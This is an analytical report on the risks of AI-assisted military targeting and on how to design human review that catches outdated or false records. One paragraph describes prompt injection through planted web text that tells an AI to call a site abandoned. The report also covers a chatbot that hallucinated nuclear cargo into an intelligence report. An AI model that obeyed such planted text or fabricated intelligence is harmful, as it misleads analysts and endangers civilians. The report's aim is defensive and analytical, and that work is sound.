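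According to Defense One, Claude's role in Maven was to connect other modules and simplify the operator's work, and it did not recommend targets directly. But an analyst who reads a summary instead of fifty documents relies on the model to keep the important facts and add none of its own.

In spring 2026, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says the military immediately began planning a response. Officials discovered the error shortly before US forces were due to board, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026). The story rests on anonymous sources,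 four according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Accounts differ on who made the mistake. The Straits Times says the analyst misidentified the cargo, while Torpey says the chatbot hallucinated, meaning that it presented a false statement as fact. Both could be true, since an analyst who passes on a chatbot's false statement has also made an error. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a campaigning newsletter's retelling of the CNN story, adds that the chatbot had combined public shipping data with classified intercepts. It says the analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. If so, the formatting may have done as much harm as the hallucination, because officers expect a trained analyst to have vetted a report in that format.

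The false claim was also easy to believe. Pfaff points out that when people cannot compare a model's output with reality, they trust it largely according to how well it fits their experience. During a war with Iran, a nuclear shipment to that country would have seemed plausible. The ship's cargo documents would have been a better guide, and readers would have had a link to them if every claim had to link to its original source.

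Links from a summary to its sources work best when each sentence points to a particular passage. The reader can then open the passage and see whether it supports the sentence. Software can confirm that the passage exists and that quotations match word for word, but the passage may still not support the claim.

Links to originals help much less with omissions. Suppose a report reads, "Probably a command post until 2019. Two residents say a clinic now uses the ground floor." A model summarises it as "The building has served as a command post." The link leads to the right report, which partly supports the summary, but the summary omits the clinic. To catch this, staff can search the originals for words such as "school" and "clinic" in every relevant language, and have the model list any passages that weaken its conclusion. They should also read some of the originals in full, because a model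 that missed the clinic once may miss it again.

Retrieved documents can also contain instructions planted by an enemy. A language model receives both its own instructions and its documents as text, so it may follow the planted ones, which is called prompt injection. For example, a web page could contain text instructing any AI that processes it to describe a site as abandoned. Developers can remove hidden passages and label outside text as untrusted, but models do not reliably ignore instructions in labelled text. It is safer to give the summarising model no power to change records or send orders, so that a successful injection can corrupt only a summary.

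An enemy could mislead an AI summary with a false statement on a convincing website, without injecting any instructions. Analysts can check whether the summary's conclusion depends on a single source by removing one source at a time and running the summary again. If leaving out one web page changes the conclusion, somebody should find out who wrote that page.

### Whether the model still performs as tested

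Even if every feed is genuine, distribution shift can make a model less accurate than it was in tests. Drift monitoring means watching for this during use. The most direct method is for analysts to check a random sample of the model's detections against better evidence each day.

Suppose 5% of a model's detections were wrong in testing, and analysts check 50 detections a day. They should find two or three errors a day on average. If they set an alarm for eight or more errors in a day, it will go off about one day in 300 even if the error rate stays at 5%. If the rate rises to 20%, the alarm has about an 81% chance of going off on the first day. A smaller rise will take longer to show. The analysts also need to check some images in which the model found nothing, because checking detections doesn't reveal what the model missed.

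It may take days to confirm whether the model's detections were correct, and some are never confirmed. In the meantime, software can compare incoming images with the test images on features such as viewing angle, brightness and sensor type. A change in these features is a sign that accuracy may have fallen, but it doesn't measure the drop. How often users reject detections is a weaker sign, because users who have come to trust the model may stop rejecting its mistakes.

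A new version of the model, or a replacement for it, needs its own tests even if the data is the same. When the Pentagon ordered suppliers to remove Claude, for instance, users could not rely on tests of Claude's summaries to judge its replacement.

Monitoring is of little use unless finding a problem triggers a response. Developers can set rules that make the system withhold an answer when an image comes from an untested angle, a record has expired, sources conflict, or a summary has no link to an original. These rules should not rely only on the model's confidence. The Air Force's overconfident experimental program would have passed any reasonable confidence threshold, but a rule that rejected images from untested sensors would have stopped it.

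When the system can't give a reliable assessment, the screen should show "not assessed" and the reason. If the field for expected civilian harm is blank or shows zero, a hurried user may conclude that no civilians are there. Without the system's assessment, people must make the assessment themselves when conditions are most confusing, and an enemy could cause this by jamming sensors. Staff therefore need to practise working without the system's answer.

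### Automated checks for outdated and civilian sites

Before the Minab strike, Palantir already had software for finding civilians near a proposed target. Its engineers presented the tool, called Collateral Concern Check, in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The user chooses a radius around the target and a set of lists, and the software searches that area for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. The lists always include the No Strike List, a global register of certain civilian facilities. Commanders decide which other lists to add and how many times to run the check during targeting.

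The No Strike List can be out of date, so a check against it alone can miss a new school. Palantir's engineers want to supplement it with phone locations and recent photographs or videos from social media and aid groups. A companion program, Target Workbench, can use AI to scan such material for signs of civilians. The user confirms or rejects each finding, and the next check can include the confirmed ones.

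This could help a great deal at a site like Minab, where the school had its own website. Phone data would be less useful there, since few seven-year-olds carry phones. Detecting no phones is also poor evidence that a building is empty in wartime, because networks fail, people switch their phones off, and spoofing can make phones appear to be in another country, as in Tel Aviv.

The search radius also affects the result. Doubling it from 100 to 200 metres quadruples the area and, in a city, may roughly quadruple the number of alerts, so busy staff will be tempted to choose the smaller radius. The result should therefore include the radius, the lists searched and the age of each list, because "no civilian sites found" could just mean that nobody had collected data on that town.

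The only public evidence about the functions Palantir added after the strike is still one unnamed person's remark that they had caught some anomalies. Palantir also has a commercial interest in promoting them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now emphasises civilian protection, and connects this to its challenge in a divided Washington.

Shabibi's analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia is not reassuring, although it concerns object detection rather than these newer checks. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

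Much of that increase came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose, from about 0.39 to 0.52. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which ended the requirement of near certainty for strikes there. These figures don't separate the software's effect from that of the new rules. The Pentagon could separate the two effects by comparing strikes that used a given check with similar strikes that did not.

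A laboratory test would be easier. Testers could collect several hundred former military sites whose later history they know, including some that became schools or clinics, and run the software on the records as they stood at the time. This would measure the software's miss rate before anyone relied on it in a war.

Specialists disagree about how useful such checks would be in a large war. David Deptula, a retired American general who led air operations over Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tools are very useful but would not apply to a war with China, where there would be thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He expects the most important targets to be far from civilians. That may be true of a buried command centre, but a list of 10,000 targets would also include ports, bridges and depots in cities. Nobody could check the whole list by hand, which seems to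 make a good automated check more valuable.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, thinks AI could help protect civilians but sees a tension between its speed and thoroughly assessing who is near a target. A force can use the time software saves to study each target more closely or to strike more targets, and the opening day in Iran suggests that striking more targets is more tempting.

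Overreliance could make a useful check harmful. Suppose a target list contains 20 schools and clinics that old records show as military. Staff who look up each site catch 14 of them, so six remain. New software catches 12 on its own. If staff keep looking and their mistakes are independent of the software's, two or three sites remain. But if they stop looking because the software has cleared the list, eight remain, two more than before the force bought the software.

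## Designing human review that can catch bad data

Automated checks will miss some bad records on a target list, and the reviewer who approves a strike may be the last person who can catch them. Policies that require human approval rarely specify what that reviewer needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. To correct an error in the data, a reviewer needs independent evidence, competence, time, authority to refuse, and confidence that they won't be punished for refusing.

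### What a reviewer needs

Independent evidence matters most because nothing else can replace it. Even an experienced analyst with plenty of time cannot tell from a 2013 photograph of a barracks that the building has since become a school.

A competent reviewer knows the work well enough to disagree with the software. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers of medical scans gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The paper also presents a theoretical model in which people find it harder to maintain their skill as the AI becomes more reliable, because they learn more from its failures than from checking its correct answers. In that model, radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI to keep their skill.

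A headquarters will not develop 90% of its targets by hand, but it could hold regular exercises in which staff develop targets without the software. The exercises need known correct answers, because *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it.

Reviewers need enough time to get the evidence as well as read it. If a new satellite image takes six hours to arrive, a ten-minute review can't include one.

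A reviewer with authority to refuse can hold a target because of a doubt, without first proving that the building is civilian. Without that authority, a reviewer who finds an eight-year-old record and has no newer image can only approve the target. A hold could automatically trigger a request for new imagery. Before the Minab strike, according to CNN's sources, senior officials ignored software alerts about old intelligence. A commander who lifts a hold should therefore have to name the new evidence that resolved the doubt.

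Penalties for refusing can be informal. A headquarters that praises the shift with the most approved targets discourages careful reviewers. Refusal records can reveal this pressure. If audits find that 5% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer has approved 2,000 in a row, that reviewer either can't see the errors or doesn't feel free to report them.

### When the reviewer consults the same record

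Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Ten of the errors are visible on the reviewer's screen, such as a bus labeled "troop carrier." The other 40 come from outdated records, and the reviewer checks them against those same records. A reviewer who catches 80% of the visible errors stops eight wrong recommendations and approves the other 42.

Adding a second reviewer helps little here because the same old records mislead both reviewers. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) explains that an error gets through two checks only when both miss it. If each reviewer missed 20% of errors and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), or two of the 50. With the same old records, however, the second reviewer can catch only the two visible errors that remain, so about 40 wrong recommendations would still get through, even with ten reviewers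 using the same screen.

| Review | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the usual screen | 8 | 42 |
| Two reviewers with the same screen | about 10 | about 40 |
| One reviewer with the usual screen, plus fresh imagery | 40 | 10 |

Fresh imagery helps much more. If it exposes 80% of the outdated cases, it stops 32 wrong recommendations on top of the reviewer's eight.

A force that lacks the satellites or drones to photograph all 1,000 sites again can start with the sites whose records are oldest. Suppose 200 of the recommendations rely on records more than a year old, and these include 36 of the 40 outdated cases. New images of those 200 sites would expose about 29 errors and leave about 13 among the 1,000 recommendations, which is most of the benefit of photographing every site again with a fifth of the imagery.

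### Experiments on automation bias

Even reviewers with good evidence may set it aside and accept the machine's answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with these features partly or fully hidden and either seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, and they could change their answer. The advice was randomly chosen to be right or wrong.

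People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers trust AI more without making them better at finding errors. However, the differences between the groups are modest, and changing an answer was sometimes the right decision.

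Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
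| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds classed as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The results for AI advice come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. About half the advice was right, so the rate of switching when the AI was wrong is roughly double the rate across all rounds. The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

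By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this but say they cannot prove it. The public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets' test and before most people had used a chatbot. The public's practice scores were also barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to the advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove that difference.

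The 44% figure concerns algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to accept it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that this was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number expected if all the easier rounds with AI advice were included (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). Cadets who answered correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer may therefore have been counted as rejecting that advice.

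People deferred much more in an experiment that gave them nothing to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images in a simulated drone mission. Each image carried a symbol for enemies or civilians and stayed on screen for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, but they did not know its responses were random.

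When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to represent real targeting procedures.

In an Australian study, by contrast, participants could see the evidence for themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed them simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether they would shoot. In simple scenes, AI labels on the people and objects made no significant difference to their answers. People seem to defer most when they have little evidence of their own, which is another reason to give a reviewer more than the system's output.

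None of these experiments tested the effect of an outdated record. The cadets had an accurate guide, and Holbrook's participants had only their memories. But a reviewer at a headquarters may be checking the recommendation against a reference that contains the same error.

### How far the results carry over to combat

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the closest simulation of a real targeting system. It ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting aid. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that people approved strikes more readily on a human officer's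 information than on the system's, but that more detailed information removed the gap. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The study is the best evidence against the view that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But it measured willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to find a false record. People who distrust an AI may still approve its recommendation because the database seems to confirm it. They may also distrust its correct warnings.

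Automation bias could be worse in real operations than in any of these experiments. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, while a fielded system may be right for weeks, which a 12-minute survey can't reproduce. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, also saw less value in checking after repeated success.

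People may also be more careful in combat than in an experiment, where a mistake kills nobody. A real strike usually involves several people, any of whom could object, but each could also assume that somebody else has checked.

The cadet experiment tested only what happened when the AI gave wrong advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gives no warning. Some users reportedly made that mistake before the Minab strike by expecting Maven to flag old records. An armed force could test for such errors by having its own staff use a familiar interface normally for months and including a few records that they ought to question but that carry no alert. The percentages from existing experiments are a poor guide to how those staff would perform.

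### When people reject correct advice

Human review can also make an accurate system's results worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* summarises studies in medicine, baggage screening and face matching. In many of them, people with a very reliable aid did better than people alone but worse than the aid alone. The article suggests that people underestimate the aid, trust human judgment more, and want to contribute because they are responsible for the result.

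*The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome* reports an experiment in which participants were told that an aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or were given no figure. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it consistently, and they looked at half as many sources of information as the other groups. The other groups did worse than they would have by accepting every suggestion.

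Human review can make results less accurate. If an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer reverses 100 answers at random, the reviewer will correct about five errors and introduce about 95, lowering accuracy from 95% to about 86%. To improve on the aid, a reviewer has to be right in more than half of the reversals, which takes evidence or skill that the aid lacks.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for targeting because it treats all mistakes as equal. Rejecting a real military target may delay a strike or let an enemy escape, while approving a strike on a school can kill a hundred children. A reviewer who holds back several sound targets for every bad one may still be doing the job well, depending on the consequences of the delay.

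Rejecting the system's advice is far more dangerous when that advice is a warning about civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

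Users may also dismiss a warning when another tool supports their first impression. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question-answering teams, found that people generally missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, that figure rose to 64.5%. Similarly, one program might label a building a barracks while another finds a website for a school at the same address. An analyst who already believes the building is a barracks may treat the label as confirmation and the website as a glitch.

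Because of these risks, delaying a strike should be easier than dismissing a warning about civilians. One reviewer's doubt should be enough to delay a strike for a short time, but dismissing a warning should require new evidence and a second person's agreement.

### Comparing changes to the interface and the team

A headquarters can ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that this can reduce overreliance. It does not eliminate the problem, since Holbrook's participants also answered first and still changed their minds most of the time after the robot disagreed. But the record shows where the reviewer and the AI disagreed, which can trigger another check before anyone decides who is right. Reviewers should also make their first judgment before they see the map label, so that they answer "What is this building?"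 rather than "Is this a barracks?"

Showing the age and source of each fact would have been useful at Minab, but a display alone may not change what people do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that stated an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A date on a target card could have the same effect if reviewers get used to approving targets with old dates. An expiry rule works even if nobody notices the date, because it holds the target automatically.

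Pfaff argues that mission-command systems should make uncertainty visible. In-Mind suggests categories such as low, medium and high, because people often struggle to use percentages. A category or a percentage can mislead if it covers only part of the question. A model may be 97% confident that it has found the building in the database, but the entry may be ten years old. The screen should therefore show confidence in the location separately from confidence in the building's current use.

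Showing reviewers a model's alternative answers helps with ordinary work but does little to help them catch the model's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong.

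Explanations have a similar problem. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that contrastive explanations, which compare one answer with another, reduce overreliance but make people reject more good advice. Free-text explanations can help non-experts but encourage blind trust when the AI is wrong. In the Israeli experiments, giving people more information made them as willing to approve a strike based on a machine's information as one based on a human officer's. That is an improvement only if the machine's information is as reliable as the officer's. A fluent explanation based on an old record could persuade reviewers to treat a school as a barracks.

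A second reviewer is most useful when they work from different sources than the first. The first could examine the system's recommendation while the second sees only the coordinates, a recent image and local reporting. They should record their conclusions before talking, because the second might otherwise copy the first. If they disagree, any action against the target should be delayed. This takes more work than having two people look at one screen, but it is the only two-reviewer arrangement that addresses the 40 outdated records in the example.

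A headquarters can also assign somebody to argue against each target. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, but Israel still failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 2023. An assigned critic may run out of new objections, or colleagues may treat them as routine. None of the experiments above tested this role.

The critic would be more useful if it searched for evidence as well as arguing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. For a suspected barracks, the critic could assume that the building is now a school and look for a website, a playground and groups of people arriving each morning. Finding none of these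 would make the military label more credible, provided the critic had looked at the right times and searched in the right language.

Funding should probably go first to separate sources for the second reviewer, then to holds on old records, because both bring new evidence into the decision. Having reviewers make a first judgment before they see the AI's answer costs little enough to add almost anywhere. Explanations and uncertainty displays can help a reviewer decide where to look, but they need testing with false records before a commander relies on them.

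### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A headquarters can measure its reviewers by planting known errors among real recommendations and counting how many they catch. Airport screening software does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In targeting, the test must never be able to cause a strike. The safest method is to test on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. If testers use the working system, each planted error needs a hidden tag that blocks any firing order, and the testers must prove that the block works before they begin.

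A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch bad data. If they catch 8 of 10 errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between about 49% and 94%. If they catch 40 of 50, the range narrows to between about 67% and 89%.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors (12 ÷ 0.6), of which eight remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

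In the example with 1,000 recommendations, suppose the testers plant only visible mistakes, such as mislabelled buses. The reviewer catches 80% of them and finds eight real errors. The calculation gives ten real errors in total (8 ÷ 0.8), with two remaining, but 42 actually remain. If the testers had planted outdated records, the reviewer would have caught none, and the headquarters would have learned that its review misses this kind of error. The test set therefore needs outdated records, false positions and reports copied from one source, as well as obvious labelling mistakes.

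The test also needs valid targets, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. It needs correct warnings about civilians too, to show whether reviewers dismiss them.

Planted errors may keep reviewers alert after a long run of good recommendations, but they could also distort measurements of how well reviewers catch errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial reports and found that it checked more when its instructions stated a higher error rate. The study did not test people, but if they respond the same way, a test in which one recommendation in ten is wrong would overstate how well they perform when the real rate is one in a hundred. Planting errors at the lower rate would be more realistic, but reviewers would have to process 5,000 recommendations to encounter 50 errors.

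In the same study, the AI reviewer needed 27 minutes to check every line of a report, and a missed error would take up ten hours. A full check therefore saved time when more than 4.5% of reports contained an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). In targeting, a missed error can kill people, so a full check would be worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

Managers should use test results mainly to improve the review. If they punish people for every missed error, reviewers may start refusing anything unfamiliar or trying to recognise the tests. If ten reviewers all miss the same outdated record, they probably need a better source rather than retraining.

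### Does review add safety or move blame?

Critics argue that human approval often protects an institution more than it protects civilians. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that neither operators nor current systems can reliably identify a targeting model's high-confidence errors in unfamiliar conditions. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgment may become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

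The critics can make a good case from the example. The reviewer approves 992 recommendations and takes responsibility for all of them, but has no way to find 40 of the 42 errors among them. Investigators could truthfully conclude that a human checked each target, and the same failure could happen again the next day.

Defenders of review reply that it can work with the right training, and Kahn and colleagues see evidence of this in the cadets' results. Shereshevsky points out that critics often assume, without evidence from military settings, that people will approve whatever a machine recommends. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* rejects the idea that the main risks lie in the technology. It suggests that, ideally, software could handle technical details and leave people more time for decisions such as whether an attack complies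 with the law.

Even the poorly equipped reviewer in the example stops eight wrong strikes, so removing that person would let those strikes go ahead unless something else caught the errors. The critics are right, however, that a reviewer's signature is weak evidence of safety. A headquarters that wants to show that its review protects civilians should be able to produce examples of targets that reviewers stopped and the rate at which they detect outdated records.

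Reminding reviewers that they are responsible may do little to improve that rate. *Check the box!* tested this with 93 people who used an AI system to choose job applicants. In the first task, those who had heard that the system could make errors clicked on detailed data about 22 times on average, compared with about 15 times for those reminded of their responsibility and 12 for the control group. Choosing an applicant is very different from choosing a target, and the numbers varied widely within each group. Still, a commander who wants more careful checks should probably start by showing reviewers real cases in which the system was wrong.

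## Setting how much time review gets

Independent evidence and the freedom to refuse are helpful only if reviewers have time to use them. A headquarters can use the number of targets, the number of reviewers on duty and the length of a proper review to work out beforehand how much time each target will get.

### Calculating the time per target

Suppose a force plans to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. The reviews will take 500 working hours, so about 21 people (500 ÷ 24) have to be on duty at all times, which requires 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If only ten people are on duty at a time, they have 14,400 minutes between them, or about 14 minutes per target. If they reject one candidate in five, they have to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, which leaves under 12 minutes for each.

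The 30 minutes is an assumption. A headquarters can find its own figure by testing reviewers on planted errors under different time limits. If reviewers catch 80% of bad records in 30 minutes but only 40% in 14, they will miss 20 more in the shorter review of a list with 50 bad records.

The strike rate does not show how long reviewers spent on each target, because they can examine deliberate targets beforehand. Thirteen reviewers working separately could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in an ordinary working week, before strikes that all take place on one day. Once an operation starts, the calculation applies to the remaining work: dynamic targets, late additions to the list, and final checks that earlier approvals still hold.

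### How a queue creates pressure to approve faster

A reviewer who takes ten minutes per case can handle six cases an hour. If five arrive each hour, there seems to be time to spare. But cases arrive irregularly, and a reviewer can't save idle minutes for the next rush. In a simple queueing model, where cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average, the long-run average delay from arrival to decision is:

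delay in hours = 1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average delay | Average number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 11 |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 59 |

At six or more arrivals an hour, the delay grows without limit. The ten-hour delay would take weeks of steady arrivals to build up. A day after starting with no backlog, the delay would be closer to two hours. But real cases often arrive in bunches, for example after a satellite pass, which makes delays longer than in the model.

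Small cuts in review time greatly shorten the delay in a queue like this. At 5.9 arrivals an hour, cutting each review from ten minutes to nine reduces the long-run delay from ten hours to about 80 minutes. Cutting another minute brings it below 40 minutes. A reviewer could save those two minutes by not comparing the record with a recent image. Everyone in the headquarters would then see the backlog shrink without knowing that the reviewer had missed an outdated record that the comparison would have exposed.

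Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists speed among three ways decision-support systems restructure human judgment. In the queueing example, speed has this effect without anyone ordering reviewers to be less careful. A second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the delay to about 13 minutes and leave the full ten minutes for each case. But a headquarters may need days to find a second reviewer, while the first can speed up immediately.

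### The pace of the Iran war

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, which CSIS says was ten times what was possible before Maven. CSIS also cites an unnamed official who credited language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He contrasted this with Iraq and Afghanistan, where bigger operations had required more people. His statement gives no figure for how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

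US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 are the source of the claim that about 20 people can match the 2,000-person cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people split between two 12-hour shifts means ten on duty at a time. If such a cell had spent the first day doing nothing but reviewing that day's full target list for Iran, each target would have received 14 minutes. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the list.

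The pace was much lower after the first day. US forces struck roughly 12,000 more targets over the next 37 days, or about 324 a day. At 30 minutes each, those reviews would take 162 hours a day, which is within the 240 hours that ten people on duty can provide. Careful review therefore seems feasible at the campaign's usual pace, even allowing for some rejected candidates. The first day was the exception, and planners had the most time to prepare for it.

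The Israeli military has said that Israel and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. But three people familiar with American vetting said older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, and the military was bringing in more analysts to vet targets. Another source said the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed Central Command's intelligence staff. If these accounts are right, staff spent a lot of time building the list but perhaps very little rechecking old entries, such as the one for the school in Minab.

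On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official. In November, Feldstein told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow, but he did not say how much time they had. A short final review would also matter much less if somebody had checked the target thoroughly the week before.

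### The reports about Lavender

The shortest review times on the public record come from Israel. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham's article *‘Lavender’* in +972 Magazine drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was that the person was male. Abraham reported that a hand check of several hundred results found a 10% error rate, after which the military let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data for each person.

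A check of the target's sex would catch a woman on the list but not a male civil defence worker. Responsible Statecraft cites the same magazine's report that approvals took a few seconds, and argues that the people in the loop only made algorithmic decisions look authorised.

Lavender reportedly made 37,000 recommendations in six weeks. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 206 hours, which one officer could do by working five hours a day for those six weeks. At 30 minutes each, it would take 18,500 hours, or 18 to 19 people on duty around the clock. Israel had just called up about 300,000 reservists. Few of them would have had the right training, but a shortage of people still doesn't seem to fully explain such short reviews.

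The Israeli military, which denies using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Even with that rule, some officers could have spent 20 seconds on a file. A log of when officers opened and approved each file could show how often this happened, but the military has not published one.

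### How time pressure affects reliance on AI

Time pressure may make people give wrong advice more weight, even if it doesn't make them follow it more often. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 trained experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. This was no more frequent under time pressure, though with only 28 participants the study could easily have missed a modest change. The experts did appear to give the wrong advice more weight when pressed for time, and their estimates got worse.

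In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and people who generally relied too much on the AI used the help differently from people who did not. An interface that works well in an unhurried test may therefore work badly in a busy headquarters. For instance, reviewers under pressure may feel they have no time to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer.

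Swaroop and colleagues also point out that relying on AI under time pressure can be sensible when the AI is likely to be right. In targeting, whether this is sensible depends on the kind of error. A hurried reviewer who trusts a good vision model to spot a ship will usually be right, but trusting the AI won't protect the reviewer from an outdated database entry.

Participants in both experiments had the material they needed on screen, but a real reviewer with 14 minutes may not have time to get it.

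### Comparing ways to give reviewers more time

A headquarters can slow the flow of recommendations, divide review time differently, do the work earlier, add people, or give some of the work to software. The table applies each option to the example with 1,000 targets and ten reviewers on duty.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Match recommendations to review capacity | At most 480 targets a day, with 30 minutes each | The list takes just over two days |
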